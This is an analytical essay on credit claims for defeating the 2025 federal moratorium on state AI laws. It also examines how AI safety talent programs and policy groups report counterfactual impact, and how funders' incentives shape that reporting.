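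Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome opposition. Budget packages can pass with a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, but its Byrd Rule excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the AI moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding in the text of June 5, which Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes. Opponents warned that states taking the new money could also risk their shares of the broadband program's existing $42.5 billion. Axios reports that the tactic backfired by drawing more scrutiny from the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules.

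The parliamentarian eventually allowed the moratorium provision, but by then opposition had spread well beyond advocacy groups. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also criticized the moratorium in the *New York Times*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most outspoken Republican opponent of the moratorium. Her state had recently passed a law to protect artists from AI imitations. On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. Axios (2025) reports that critics immediately objected to a condition on the exemptions, which would have required states to show that their laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI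 systems. A law written to restrict AI might well have failed that test.

Nguyen reconstructs the next day in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who heads the advocacy group Article III Project, phoned Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the show *War Room*. Davis asked for the show's first hour to attack the deal. After that hour Bannon called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support. At about 6 p.m. he announced on air that she was withdrawing from the deal, and two hours later she confirmed it. At 9 p.m. she filed an amendment to strike the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor.

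Supporters of the moratorium hoped that Trump would back it publicly during the night, but he made no statement. The Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025) records that senators adopted Blackburn's amendment at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no.

### The groups that say they led

ARI says it "led the campaign" to stop the moratorium, and Encode says it "built and still run[s]" the coalition against such bans. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, says in *250+ Orgs to Congress* that it also "led a campaign". Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders called the result a "monumental win for Republican Governors" and credited Blackburn with leading the effort, according to WPLN, a Nashville radio station.

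Several overlapping coalitions opposed the moratorium, so more than one group can have led a campaign against it, but ARI's wording implies that there was only one campaign. Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* presents a letter to House leaders from more than 140 organizations. Encode (2025) announced another letter, also from more than 140 groups, and said it had led that coalition with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. Encode's current list of wins leaves out those three partners. A further coalition of more than 130 groups attacked the Cruz–Blackburn deal in a letter that both ARI and Encode signed.

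ARI also claimed more credit over time for a letter from 260 state lawmakers. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names five of the groups that organized it: ARI, Encode, Common Sense, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. When the letter came out, ARI's announcement (MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*) didn't mention ARI's involvement. After the Senate vote, ARI said it had "helped to organize" the lawmakers (MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*). Its success stories now say it "coordinated" the letter.

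The early silence makes sense because a letter from lawmakers is more persuasive if it doesn't look like an advocacy group's work. "Coordinated" may also be accurate, but a donor reading it would no longer learn that other groups helped.

The table sets out what each claim concerns and what could support it.

| Claim | One group or several | Step it could have changed | Evidence that would help |
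|---|---|---|---|
| ARI led the campaign | One | The growth of opposition before the deal | Other organizers agreeing that ARI led |
| The moratorium would likely have passed without ARI and other groups | Several, not named | Any step before the final vote | Senators or their staff explaining how they would have voted |
| Encode built the coalition | One | The growth of opposition, and the attack on the deal | Records of who recruited the members |
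| Davis and Bannon's campaign killed the moratorium | Two people and their audience | Blackburn's withdrawal and Trump's silence | Accounts from Blackburn's office and the White House |
| Republican governors won | Several | Republican senators' willingness to object | Senators saying that their governors influenced them |

ARI's claim about what would have happened is the most believable of the five, partly because it covers so many organizations. If "other advocacy organizations" includes the Article III Project, ARI is claiming that the moratorium would have survived if hardly anyone had campaigned against it. The claim is much harder to defend if the phrase means only ARI's own partners, because Davis and Bannon would probably still have attacked the deal.

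### Who changed Blackburn's mind

The case for crediting the AI safety groups depends largely on events between Sunday night and Monday evening. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that LawAI published an analysis on Sunday night finding that the compromise might not protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Advocacy groups brought it to Senate leaders' attention on Monday. In Transformer's view, Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the work of Encode, ARI, LawAI and others.

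But Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the reversal was entirely due to Davis and Bannon. Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, and that he had urged the White House to stay out of it. The Associated Press reports that he also texted Trump directly. Bannon clearly had access to Blackburn, since he announced her decision two hours before she did, but her spokesperson disputed that he had persuaded her to abandon the deal.

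Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, told Nguyen that Davis and Bannon's account was basically right. This is fairly strong evidence, because the institute funds Encode and had an obvious reason to credit the safety groups instead. But it also had a reason to be generous to powerful new allies on the right.

According to Axios, Blackburn's own main motives were her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long effort to pass children's online safety laws in Congress. When she withdrew, she said the provision could let Big Tech exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Davis used similar language, and in 2026 the Article III Project was campaigning for "children, communities, conservatives, and creators". The similar wording suggests they shared a way of talking about the issue, but Davis may have taken it from her.

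LawAI may also have influenced Blackburn through Davis, who told Bannon on Monday morning that the compromise was worse than the original, hours after LawAI published its analysis. If Davis learned about the problem from that analysis, Blackburn might have kept the deal had either of them done nothing. If he spotted the problem himself, her office received two independent warnings, and one might have been enough. An investigator could start by asking Davis when he first heard about the "undue burden" condition and who told him.

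The evidence so far suggests that pressure on Monday changed the outcome, since people on both sides expected that morning that the deal would hold. Davis and Bannon probably deserve a large share of the credit for that day. The safety groups have a better claim to credit for the preceding weeks, when they helped make the moratorium controversial enough that Cruz had to bargain with Blackburn. But governors, attorneys general and Republican state lawmakers, many of whom wanted to protect their own laws, also objected during those weeks.

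### Why a vote of 99 to 1 says so little

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and the other 47 senators, Democrats and their allies, opposed the moratorium. Removing it took 51 votes because an amendment fails on a tie. The table follows Nguyen's account of how the votes came together.

| Votes for removing the moratorium | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and their allies | 47 | The moratorium stays |
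| Adding Josh Hawley and Rand Paul | 49 | The moratorium stays |
| Adding Blackburn | 50 | A tie, so the moratorium stays |
| Adding Susan Collins | 51 | The moratorium goes, with no votes to spare |
| The recorded vote | 99 | The moratorium goes, with 48 votes to spare |

The amendment received 99 votes, so as many as 48 of its supporters could have switched sides without changing the result. If it had received only 51, every vote would have mattered. The result was again overdetermined, but mostly because senators joined the majority after the outcome was already clear. Few wanted to be on record supporting an unpopular provision that was going to lose. Even Cruz endorsed the amendment, acknowledging that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

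Despite the final vote, the moratorium had a chance of passing, and the campaigns against it were needed. But they did not win over all 52 Republicans who voted against it. Most of those senators probably followed the few who had already decided, though Nguyen treats the 52 votes as a demonstration of the populists' power. The think tank Center for American Progress argues in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that the moratorium failed because of how Cruz had drafted it to satisfy the reconciliation rules, not because nearly every senator opposed a ban.

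An evaluator should therefore concentrate on the few Republicans whose votes were in doubt before the result became clear. ARI, Encode and Davis don't explain Collins's support, which brought the count to 51. Woolf also names Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republicans who rebelled. If his vote was already certain, the Democrats, Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins would have made 51 without Blackburn. In that case, her change of mind may have mattered because it made rebelling politically safer for other Republicans, rather than because of her own vote.

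### The Chamber of Commerce's win

The losing side also claimed a victory. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, says it "pursued and won" House passage of the moratorium. It acknowledges that this version of the bill did not become law, but still counts the House vote as an achievement.

The House margin was so narrow that one different vote could have changed the result. But members were voting on a 940-page budget package, and Greene says she didn't know the moratorium was in it. The Chamber's lobbying could have mattered more when the House committee decided to include the provision, but Thierer had already supplied the idea, and technology companies were lobbying for it too. To support its claim, the Chamber would need evidence about the committee's decision, such as a draft that changed after the Chamber intervened.

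The Chamber also says it persuaded the administration to consider states' AI regulations when awarding federal funds, a policy included in America's AI Action Plan. IAPS says it contributed to other parts of the plan. A plan that long can include advice from groups that want very different things, so each can truthfully claim some success.

### A campaign about children and artists

Opponents of the moratorium hardly mentioned catastrophic risk in public. After the vote, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the moratorium had threatened children's online safety laws, protections for artists and consumer safeguards. Encode and its partners warned about sexualized AI companions and social media recommendations, though they also mentioned whistleblowers. Thierer, who was on the losing side, told the Associated Press that Republicans' hostility to Big Tech had made the difference.

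Catastrophic risk may still have mattered behind the scenes, since some of the most active groups exist partly because of it. Campaigners also had good reason to use the arguments that would persuade the most senators. But Blackburn was willing to accept a moratorium when she thought child-safety and creator laws were exempt. Transformer therefore calls the result a victory more for groups opposed to big technology companies than for AI safety, and argues that a moratorium blocking only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed.

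If Transformer is right, a donor who cares mainly about catastrophes shouldn't treat the vote as evidence of strong support for laws to prevent them. The vote could still have been very valuable to that donor, whatever the senators' reasons, because the moratorium was broad enough to threaten laws such as SB 53.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, quotes its co-executive director, Amba Kak, as saying of such coalitions that it is easier to agree on what people don't want than on what they want. A group that can assemble 130 organizations against a ban may not be able to keep them united behind a law on catastrophic risk.

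### What happened after the vote

Supporters of federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, soon tried again. In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard, and House Republicans considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December after objections within their own party (Belanger, 2025, in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). Demand Progress had organized a protest letter from more than 250 groups. ARI credited the defeat to a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and workers, without claiming to have led it (MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*).

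The campaign may have mattered less this time. Outside reconciliation, preemption would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so it could have failed even without most of the campaign. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will require support from both parties. Groups that claim a series of victories over preemption should say how likely each attempt was to pass without their opposition.

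The Trump administration also tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also reports that the White House published a framework in March 2026 in which it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, and that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override some of them.

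Neither the order nor the proposed statement can repeal a state law, but pressure may lead a state to change its own law. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original. The state may have had other reasons, but if the lawsuits contributed, the administration achieved in one state part of what the moratorium would have done.

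In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all cover at least one of these areas. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to protect children.

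This resembles the narrower ban that Transformer thought would have passed in 2025. It is an imperfect test of that view because Obernolte and Trahan are offering federal rules in exchange and, outside reconciliation, would normally need 60 Senate votes. Some opponents of the moratorium might accept that exchange. Carson said in 2025 that there was room to debate targeted preemption alongside a federal framework. Davis has also accepted preemption if it comes with enforceable safeguards, according to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*. Their victory was therefore over a ban that offered no federal protections in return, and it didn't settle whether federal law should override state law.

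By early December 2026, 17 months after the Senate vote, Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI rules. This delay is a real gain for the moratorium's opponents, even if Congress later passes such a law. During those months, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed their states' AI laws.

Encode lists those three laws and the defeat of the moratorium as four separate wins, but their benefits overlap. Suppose each law is worth 100 units, the moratorium would have blocked all three, and its defeat did nothing else. The three laws together are then worth 300 units and so is the defeat, but the total gain is 300, not 600. The real overlap is probably smaller, because the final version of the moratorium applied only to states that took the new broadband money, and California might have refused it. Still, even a single organization can double count by listing both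 a law and the defeat of a bill that would have blocked it.

The victory may also have set back the Kids Online Safety Act, Blackburn's main bill. A technology lobbyist told Axios that by abandoning her deal with Cruz, Blackburn had stopped whatever progress the bill was still making. The lobbyist may have exaggerated, since the bill already faced opposition in the House. None of the groups celebrating the vote mention this possible setback, although many of them had campaigned in the name of children's safety.

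Safety organizations may next claim credit for a change in Trahan's position. The June draft included a three-year override of state laws, but in November 2026 she called for federal rules to set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. In between, Americans for Responsible Innovation worked with Encode, Demand Progress and others to gather thousands of petitions against the draft from voters in Massachusetts, her home state. It is plausible that the petitions influenced her, since they targeted her and came before the change. But Democrats had also just won control of the House from January, so she had less need to compromise with Republicans. Her staff could help separate the two explanations by saying whether she decided before the election to change the bill.

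## How often published claims say what would have happened anyway

Few impact claims include a statement of what the organization thinks would have happened anyway. Even if an organization can't prove its petitions changed Trahan's mind, it can say what it thinks she would have done without them. When training programs make such statements, the evidence comes from their own participants.

### Seventeen talent programs

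In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited 17 programs that bring people into AI safety. The auditor was new to the field and had no stake in any of the programs. The audit included MATS, BlueDot Impact, LASR Labs, Talos, ERA, AI Safety Camp and the Horizon Fellowship, but not GovAI's fellowship. The auditor used AI tools to find and extract each program's published results, then checked every figure against the live page.

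| What a program could publish | Programs that had, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |
| A cost per outcome that includes all its spending | 1 |

Some programs discuss what would have happened to their participants without the program, but they rely only on the participants' own answers. MATS asked about this in its 2024 alumni survey, one of the two surveys with a published response rate. No program had published anything on whether employers would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

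The lack of comparison groups is the most serious gap, because the programs already have most of what they need to create them. They reject most applicants, and they have those applicants' scores and contact details. But the gap is easier to excuse in a program as small as LASR than in one as large as MATS.

The table also covers only what programs publish, which can be less than they know. ML4Good, for example, published its assessment only after reading the audit. ML4Good wasn't one of the 17, so the counts don't change, but some of the 17 may have similar documents that only a funder has seen.

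The auditor criticized BlueDot most sharply, for claiming that 25% of graduates find impactful roles without giving a definition, denominator or method. The criticism is fair to that figure, BlueDot's most prominent, but a little hard on BlueDot, which explained its method and gave its numbers in a more informative study of its 2022 course.

The auditor estimates that AI safety talent programs have received at least $70 million. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If a quarter of them were close to their program's admission cutoff, at least 500 people would be just above it, more than the roughly 385 that a simple near-miss comparison needs to detect an effect of 10 percentage points. So the field as a whole has enough people for a good study, although hardly any single program does.

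### Six policy groups

Policy groups have no rejected applicants to follow up, so they need different questions. The next table applies five questions to the current impact pages or latest annual reports of six groups: ARI, Encode, GovAI, Gradient Institute, the Centre for Future Generations and the Institute for Security and Technology. The Centre for Future Generations is a Brussels think tank on emerging technologies, and its 2025 results come from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology is an American think tank that works on AI, cybersecurity and nuclear weapons, and its results come from its *2025 Annual Report*.

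A group gets a "yes" on the counterfactual only if it states what would have happened without it. It counts as naming a contributor only if it names another organization that worked toward a result it claims. Naming a partner in an event or a research project is not enough. Any quotation or document from outside the group counts as an outside source, regardless of what it proves. For the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the answers cover the chief executive's letter and the accounts of six projects.

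| Group | States a counterfactual | Names another contributor | Warns against adding claims up | Cites an outside source | Reports a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Centre for Future Generations | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Encode | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| GovAI | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gradient Institute | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| IST | No | No | No | Yes | No |
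| Total | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

This is a convenience sample of groups that publish a substantial account of their results, so it isn't representative of the field. Even if the six groups had been chosen at random and none had reported a failure, the share of all such groups that report one could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level.

Only ARI states what would have happened otherwise, in its claim about the moratorium on state AI laws. Encode comes close in a claim about OpenAI's recent restructuring, which gave the company's for-profit business a larger role. Encode says it "improved the outcome" by filing a legal brief and helping to lead the Not For Private Gain campaign. This implies that the outcome would otherwise have been worse, but Encode neither says how nor names the campaign's other leaders. It links to an announcement from Delaware's attorney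 general, who reviewed the deal and is an obvious candidate for some of the credit.

Of the six groups, only Gradient names another organization when describing a policy result. It mentions Good Ancestors Policy in its account of the Australian AI Safety Institute. It also acknowledges that many others contributed, which is the closest any of the six comes to warning readers not to add the claims together.

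The outside sources are less helpful than the four "yes" answers suggest. Most of Encode's links lead to announcements that a bill has passed or to the laws themselves, which prove only that the laws exist. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) quotes a Norwegian member of parliament, Peter Frølich, as saying he had never learned so much about a new topic in one meeting. This is good evidence that he found the briefing useful, but he doesn't mention changing a policy because of it.

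IST has more direct testimony about its influence. A longtime leader at a frontier AI company told the institute that its July 2025 crisis exercise "had a profound influence on the direction of our research". Someone in that position would know, but the speaker is anonymous and the quotation doesn't identify any research that changed. IST also says that its work inspired a tracker on Anthropic's website. Anthropic could confirm this in a sentence, just as it credited ARC Evals with inspiring its first safety policy.

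The same exercise is the closest any of the six comes to reporting a failure. IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, writes that it was not going well, because people from industry and government each expected the other side to know how to use the AI tools. He wondered whether the institute had wasted its chance. Praise followed, and his account ends by presenting the exercise as a success. It may well have been one, since the confusion taught the participants something, but none of the six describes a project that simply didn't work.

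Knowing an organization's failures helps readers interpret its successes. Encode lists eight wins, but the list doesn't show how many serious attempts it made. Eight wins in ten attempts would be an exceptional record for a small advocacy group, but if it made eighty, the wins might include several bills that were going to pass anyway.

### When silence misleads

GovAI's account of its policy work is probably the least misleading of the six, even though it has the worst row in the table, with five answers of "no". GovAI mostly lists activities and rarely claims that they changed anything, so few of its claims need a counterfactual.

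One way to test a claim is to add the words "which would have happened anyway". They make little sense after a statement that GovAI hosted a seminar, because the seminar was GovAI's own doing, so an organization that leaves out the counterfactual there is being modest, or at least doing no harm. But if Congress would have considered a new policy anyway, there is no reason to mention it in an organization's annual report. When the report leaves out the counterfactual, readers are left to assume that Congress would not have considered the policy without the organization.

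IST's account of its work on school cybersecurity doesn't say what would have happened without it. The institute brought together 13 national education organizations, then published a memo and sent Congress recommendations on using the federal fund for school broadband to pay for cybersecurity as well. IST writes that "the result speaks for itself" and reports that Congress is now considering the change. But IST also mentions that Congress had already begun to signal that it would reform the fund, and that a $200 million government pilot had attracted far more demand than it could meet. Lawmakers therefore had good reasons to consider the change without IST's memo. The memo may still have made them more likely to include cybersecurity, and the claim would have been reasonable if IST had said how much more likely.

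CFG gives readers more information for judging its influence. It says its January 2025 report on a "CERN for AI", a large public research institution modeled on Europe's particle physics laboratory, "helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda". It also notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had raised the idea in 2024, before CFG published either of its reports on it. So CFG didn't originate the idea, which already had the most powerful supporter available in Brussels. CFG may have added a detailed design and some pressure to keep going. It doesn't estimate how far the idea would have got on von der Leyen's support alone, but it discloses the main reason to doubt that its own work was decisive.

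A heading can also imply credit. Encode lists its results under "Recent wins" and ARI uses "Success Stories". Under headings like these, even a bare statement that a law passed becomes a claim to have helped pass it. GovAI lists its events under "Notable External Engagements", which implies only that the events took place.

GovAI's omission is harder to excuse for careers. Its report gives its 60% placement rate twice without discussing how many of those alumni would have found such jobs without the fellowship. A placement is an outcome in someone else's life rather than an activity of GovAI's, and readers will naturally give the fellowship some of the credit. GovAI has just built its first comprehensive database of what alumni did after its programs, so adding applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a natural next step.

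ARI has the only "yes" in that column, but its evidence for the counterfactual is thin, so the counterfactual may be wrong. Stating it still gives critics a more definite claim to dispute than saying that ARI "helped".

### What funders reward

AI Safety Camp, which has a small budget and has never had a grant from a major funder, was the only one of the 17 talent programs to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, including the least favorable estimate. BlueDot has raised $35 million and publishes its 25% figure without explaining the method behind it. The auditor concluded that programs with more money tend to be less rigorous.

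Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that this was a selection effect, since the camp commissioned the assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and better-funded programs had no strong reason to do the same. That seems right, but it is an uncomfortable defense, because if programs seek outside evidence only when they are short of money, the largest grants go to programs that were never asked to produce any in public.

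The pattern is also less consistent than the auditor suggests. MATS has the most money of the 17, according to Kidd, yet the auditor ranks it among the most open. A few striking cases can't establish a general relationship between wealth and rigor.

Cost can't explain why large programs don't commission assessments. The camp paid $10,000 for its assessment, which is between 3% and 17% of its annual budget but only about 0.05% of the cash donations MATS received in 2025. A proper study with a comparison group would cost more, but a program the size of MATS could afford many of them.

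A bigger deterrent is probably that the program would look worse. Suppose two fellowships each place 80% of their alumni in safety jobs. One follows up with its near-miss applicants, finds that 60% of them also got such jobs, and reports an effect of 20 percentage points. The other publishes only the 80%. A donor who compares the two headline figures will prefer the second fellowship, though the first may be just as good and has been more honest. AI Safety Camp is in roughly this position. Its assessors estimated that it changed the careers of 5–10% of participants, and a donor could compare that figure with LASR's 90%, which measures something different.

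No program wants to be the first to publish the smaller number left after subtracting what would have happened anyway, so a funder has to ask all of them for it at once.

The incentives also affect where figures appear. LASR gives its 90% only in recruitment posts, and Talos gives its 70% only in an appeal for donations. Neither has published a report on its results. MATS and ARENA have, and their reports give more modest figures along with the limitations. A recruitment post is short and its readers want to know whether to apply, so nobody expects it to discuss response rates. The auditor also found that several organizations gave different figures in different places, such as a blog post and a job advertisement. The most likely reason is that staff updated one and forgot the other, but applicants can't tell which figure to believe.

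Funders don't always demand much more. Kairos, another organization in the audit, had just raised $50 million on the basis of a self-described "shallow" retrospective of around 80 people. Its funders may have known more than the retrospective contained, but other programs will have noticed that a shallow retrospective was enough to raise the money.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for career organizations shows that a funder can care about evidence and still get little of it from applicants. Coefficient Giving had put the chance of receiving more than 40 applications at only 25%, but it received many times that number and reviewed 111 in more detail. It estimated the social benefit of about 85% of the grants it recommended and reports an average of roughly $5,500 in benefit per dollar, though it warns that the numbers are early and uncertain. That average doesn't help much in judging whether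 a particular program works. At least one grantee, the ODI Fellowship, which places economists in the governments of poorer countries, will use the money to study its long-term effects on careers and institutions.

Some people think programs should spend less time working out what would have happened without them. One commenter on the audit argued that talent programs obviously work and certainly aren't hurting anyone, so they should hire a good manager, choose a short-term target and improve quickly. Speed is reasonable if powerful AI is only a few years away, but the manager still has to choose a target that tracks the program's effect. Programs may also do harm, since some alumni go on to make AI more powerful.

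### Private assessments and public ones

Kidd also told the auditor that Coefficient Giving has carried out several very thorough investigations of MATS's impact but has shared none of them publicly. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees.

Kidd at first doubted that an independent analysis would be better than these. Coefficient Giving employs many of the people who know most about evaluating AI safety work, and the evaluation is unusually hard. The work is meant to lower the risk of catastrophe, but nobody can observe that risk, and the results people can observe may be misleading. Kidd's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and the field still disagrees about whether it has made AI safer or more dangerous, so counting papers on it would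 not show whether the research reduced risk.

One critic replied that AI safety groups too often think their field is so unusual that normal rules don't apply to them, including the rule, which almost everyone accepts, that outsiders make better judges than insiders. The critic added that a grantmaker's job is to find the best grants available, which is related to measuring what a program changed but isn't the same. For example, GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, decides whether a diarrhea treatment is worth funding but relies on specialists to measure what the treatment does. Another critic thought that understanding AI safety and analyzing impact were separate skills, and that few people in the field had any training in impact analysis.

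Kidd then agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by a program or its funder, and said he would pay for a GiveWell for AI safety if that weren't an obvious conflict of interest. His remaining objection was that such a team would need people with a deep understanding of AI safety strategy, whom grantmakers are already struggling to hire.

That objection applies to only half of the evaluation. A competent social scientist with no opinion on reinforcement learning could study whether MATS changed someone's career, since that is a question about applicants and jobs. Deciding whether the new career makes the world safer takes specialist judgment, and reasonable experts will disagree. An outside team could publish the first result and let each funder judge the second question for itself. This wouldn't work as well for MATS's most unusual results, such as a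 new research organization, because the evaluator has to understand the work to judge whether someone else would have done it.

Grantmakers can also do only so much evaluation themselves. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds MATS, BlueDot and many others, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* puts the team at 11 people, so each was responsible for about $13.6 million on average. Some large grants may still get the close attention Kidd describes, but smaller ones probably can't.

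The team isn't a neutral judge of these programs either, because it chose to fund them. In the same essay, Asya Bergal, a member of the team, uses its 2023 survey to argue that more people should do this kind of work. In the survey, 60% of respondents named a program or organization the team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. Bergal acknowledges weaknesses in the survey, including that some respondents came through the organizations under study and that all of them knew who was asking. Even without these weaknesses, a survey of this kind wouldn't show which respondents would have ended up in the same job anyway.

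An unpublished assessment, however good, helps only the funder who has it. In MATS's case, that funder is the source of nearly all the money. But small donors, applicants choosing between MATS and a job, and other programs that want to copy what works can't use the assessment, and outsiders can't check its method. They know that Coefficient Giving keeps funding MATS, which suggests that it liked what it found, but a funder may also renew a grant because it has few better options.

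Secrecy has some advantages. Grantees may be more candid with a funder that won't publish what they say, and staff can write more bluntly about a program's weaknesses. Programs that knew exactly how Coefficient Giving scored them might also work toward the score.

Coefficient Giving could keep most of these advantages and still publish much more. A commenter who had tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety groups for Manifund, a funding platform, suggested starting with its rough calculations for grants above $10 million, which the commenter thought would be far better than nothing. Bergal's essay reports the survey's counts but not what individual respondents wrote, which makes it a reasonable model for handling sensitive material. A page on each large grant could similarly give the estimated effect, the range of uncertainty and what the evaluators compared the program with,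 while leaving out remarks about particular people.

Common standards would help with the programs' own reports, and Coefficient Giving has twice said that it might set some. In June 2025 it reviewed 40 applications from groups that raise money for effective charities. For these groups, the counterfactual is what donors would have given anyway. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP* (Basnak, 2025) reported that applicants estimated this in widely varying ways, and that the funder was "considering an internal project to help set and share clearer standards". Fourteen months later, Coefficient Giving wrote nearly the same sentence about career organizations.

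Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* lists better evaluation as one of its giving and careers program's areas of work. The program has also moved toward a broader view of impact that includes influencing major funders and strengthening policy relationships. Those results are harder to count than donations or jobs and much easier to exaggerate, so the standards would need to cover them too.

A basic standard could require a talent program to report how many alumni it traced, how it found them, and what became of the applicants who just missed a place. A policy group could name the others who worked on each result and estimate how likely the result would have been without its own work. But both of Coefficient Giving's statements came from its giving and careers team, whose 2026 grants went to many causes, most often global health. A different team funds MATS and BlueDot, and unless that team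 adopts the standards too, the programs in the audit won't have to meet them.
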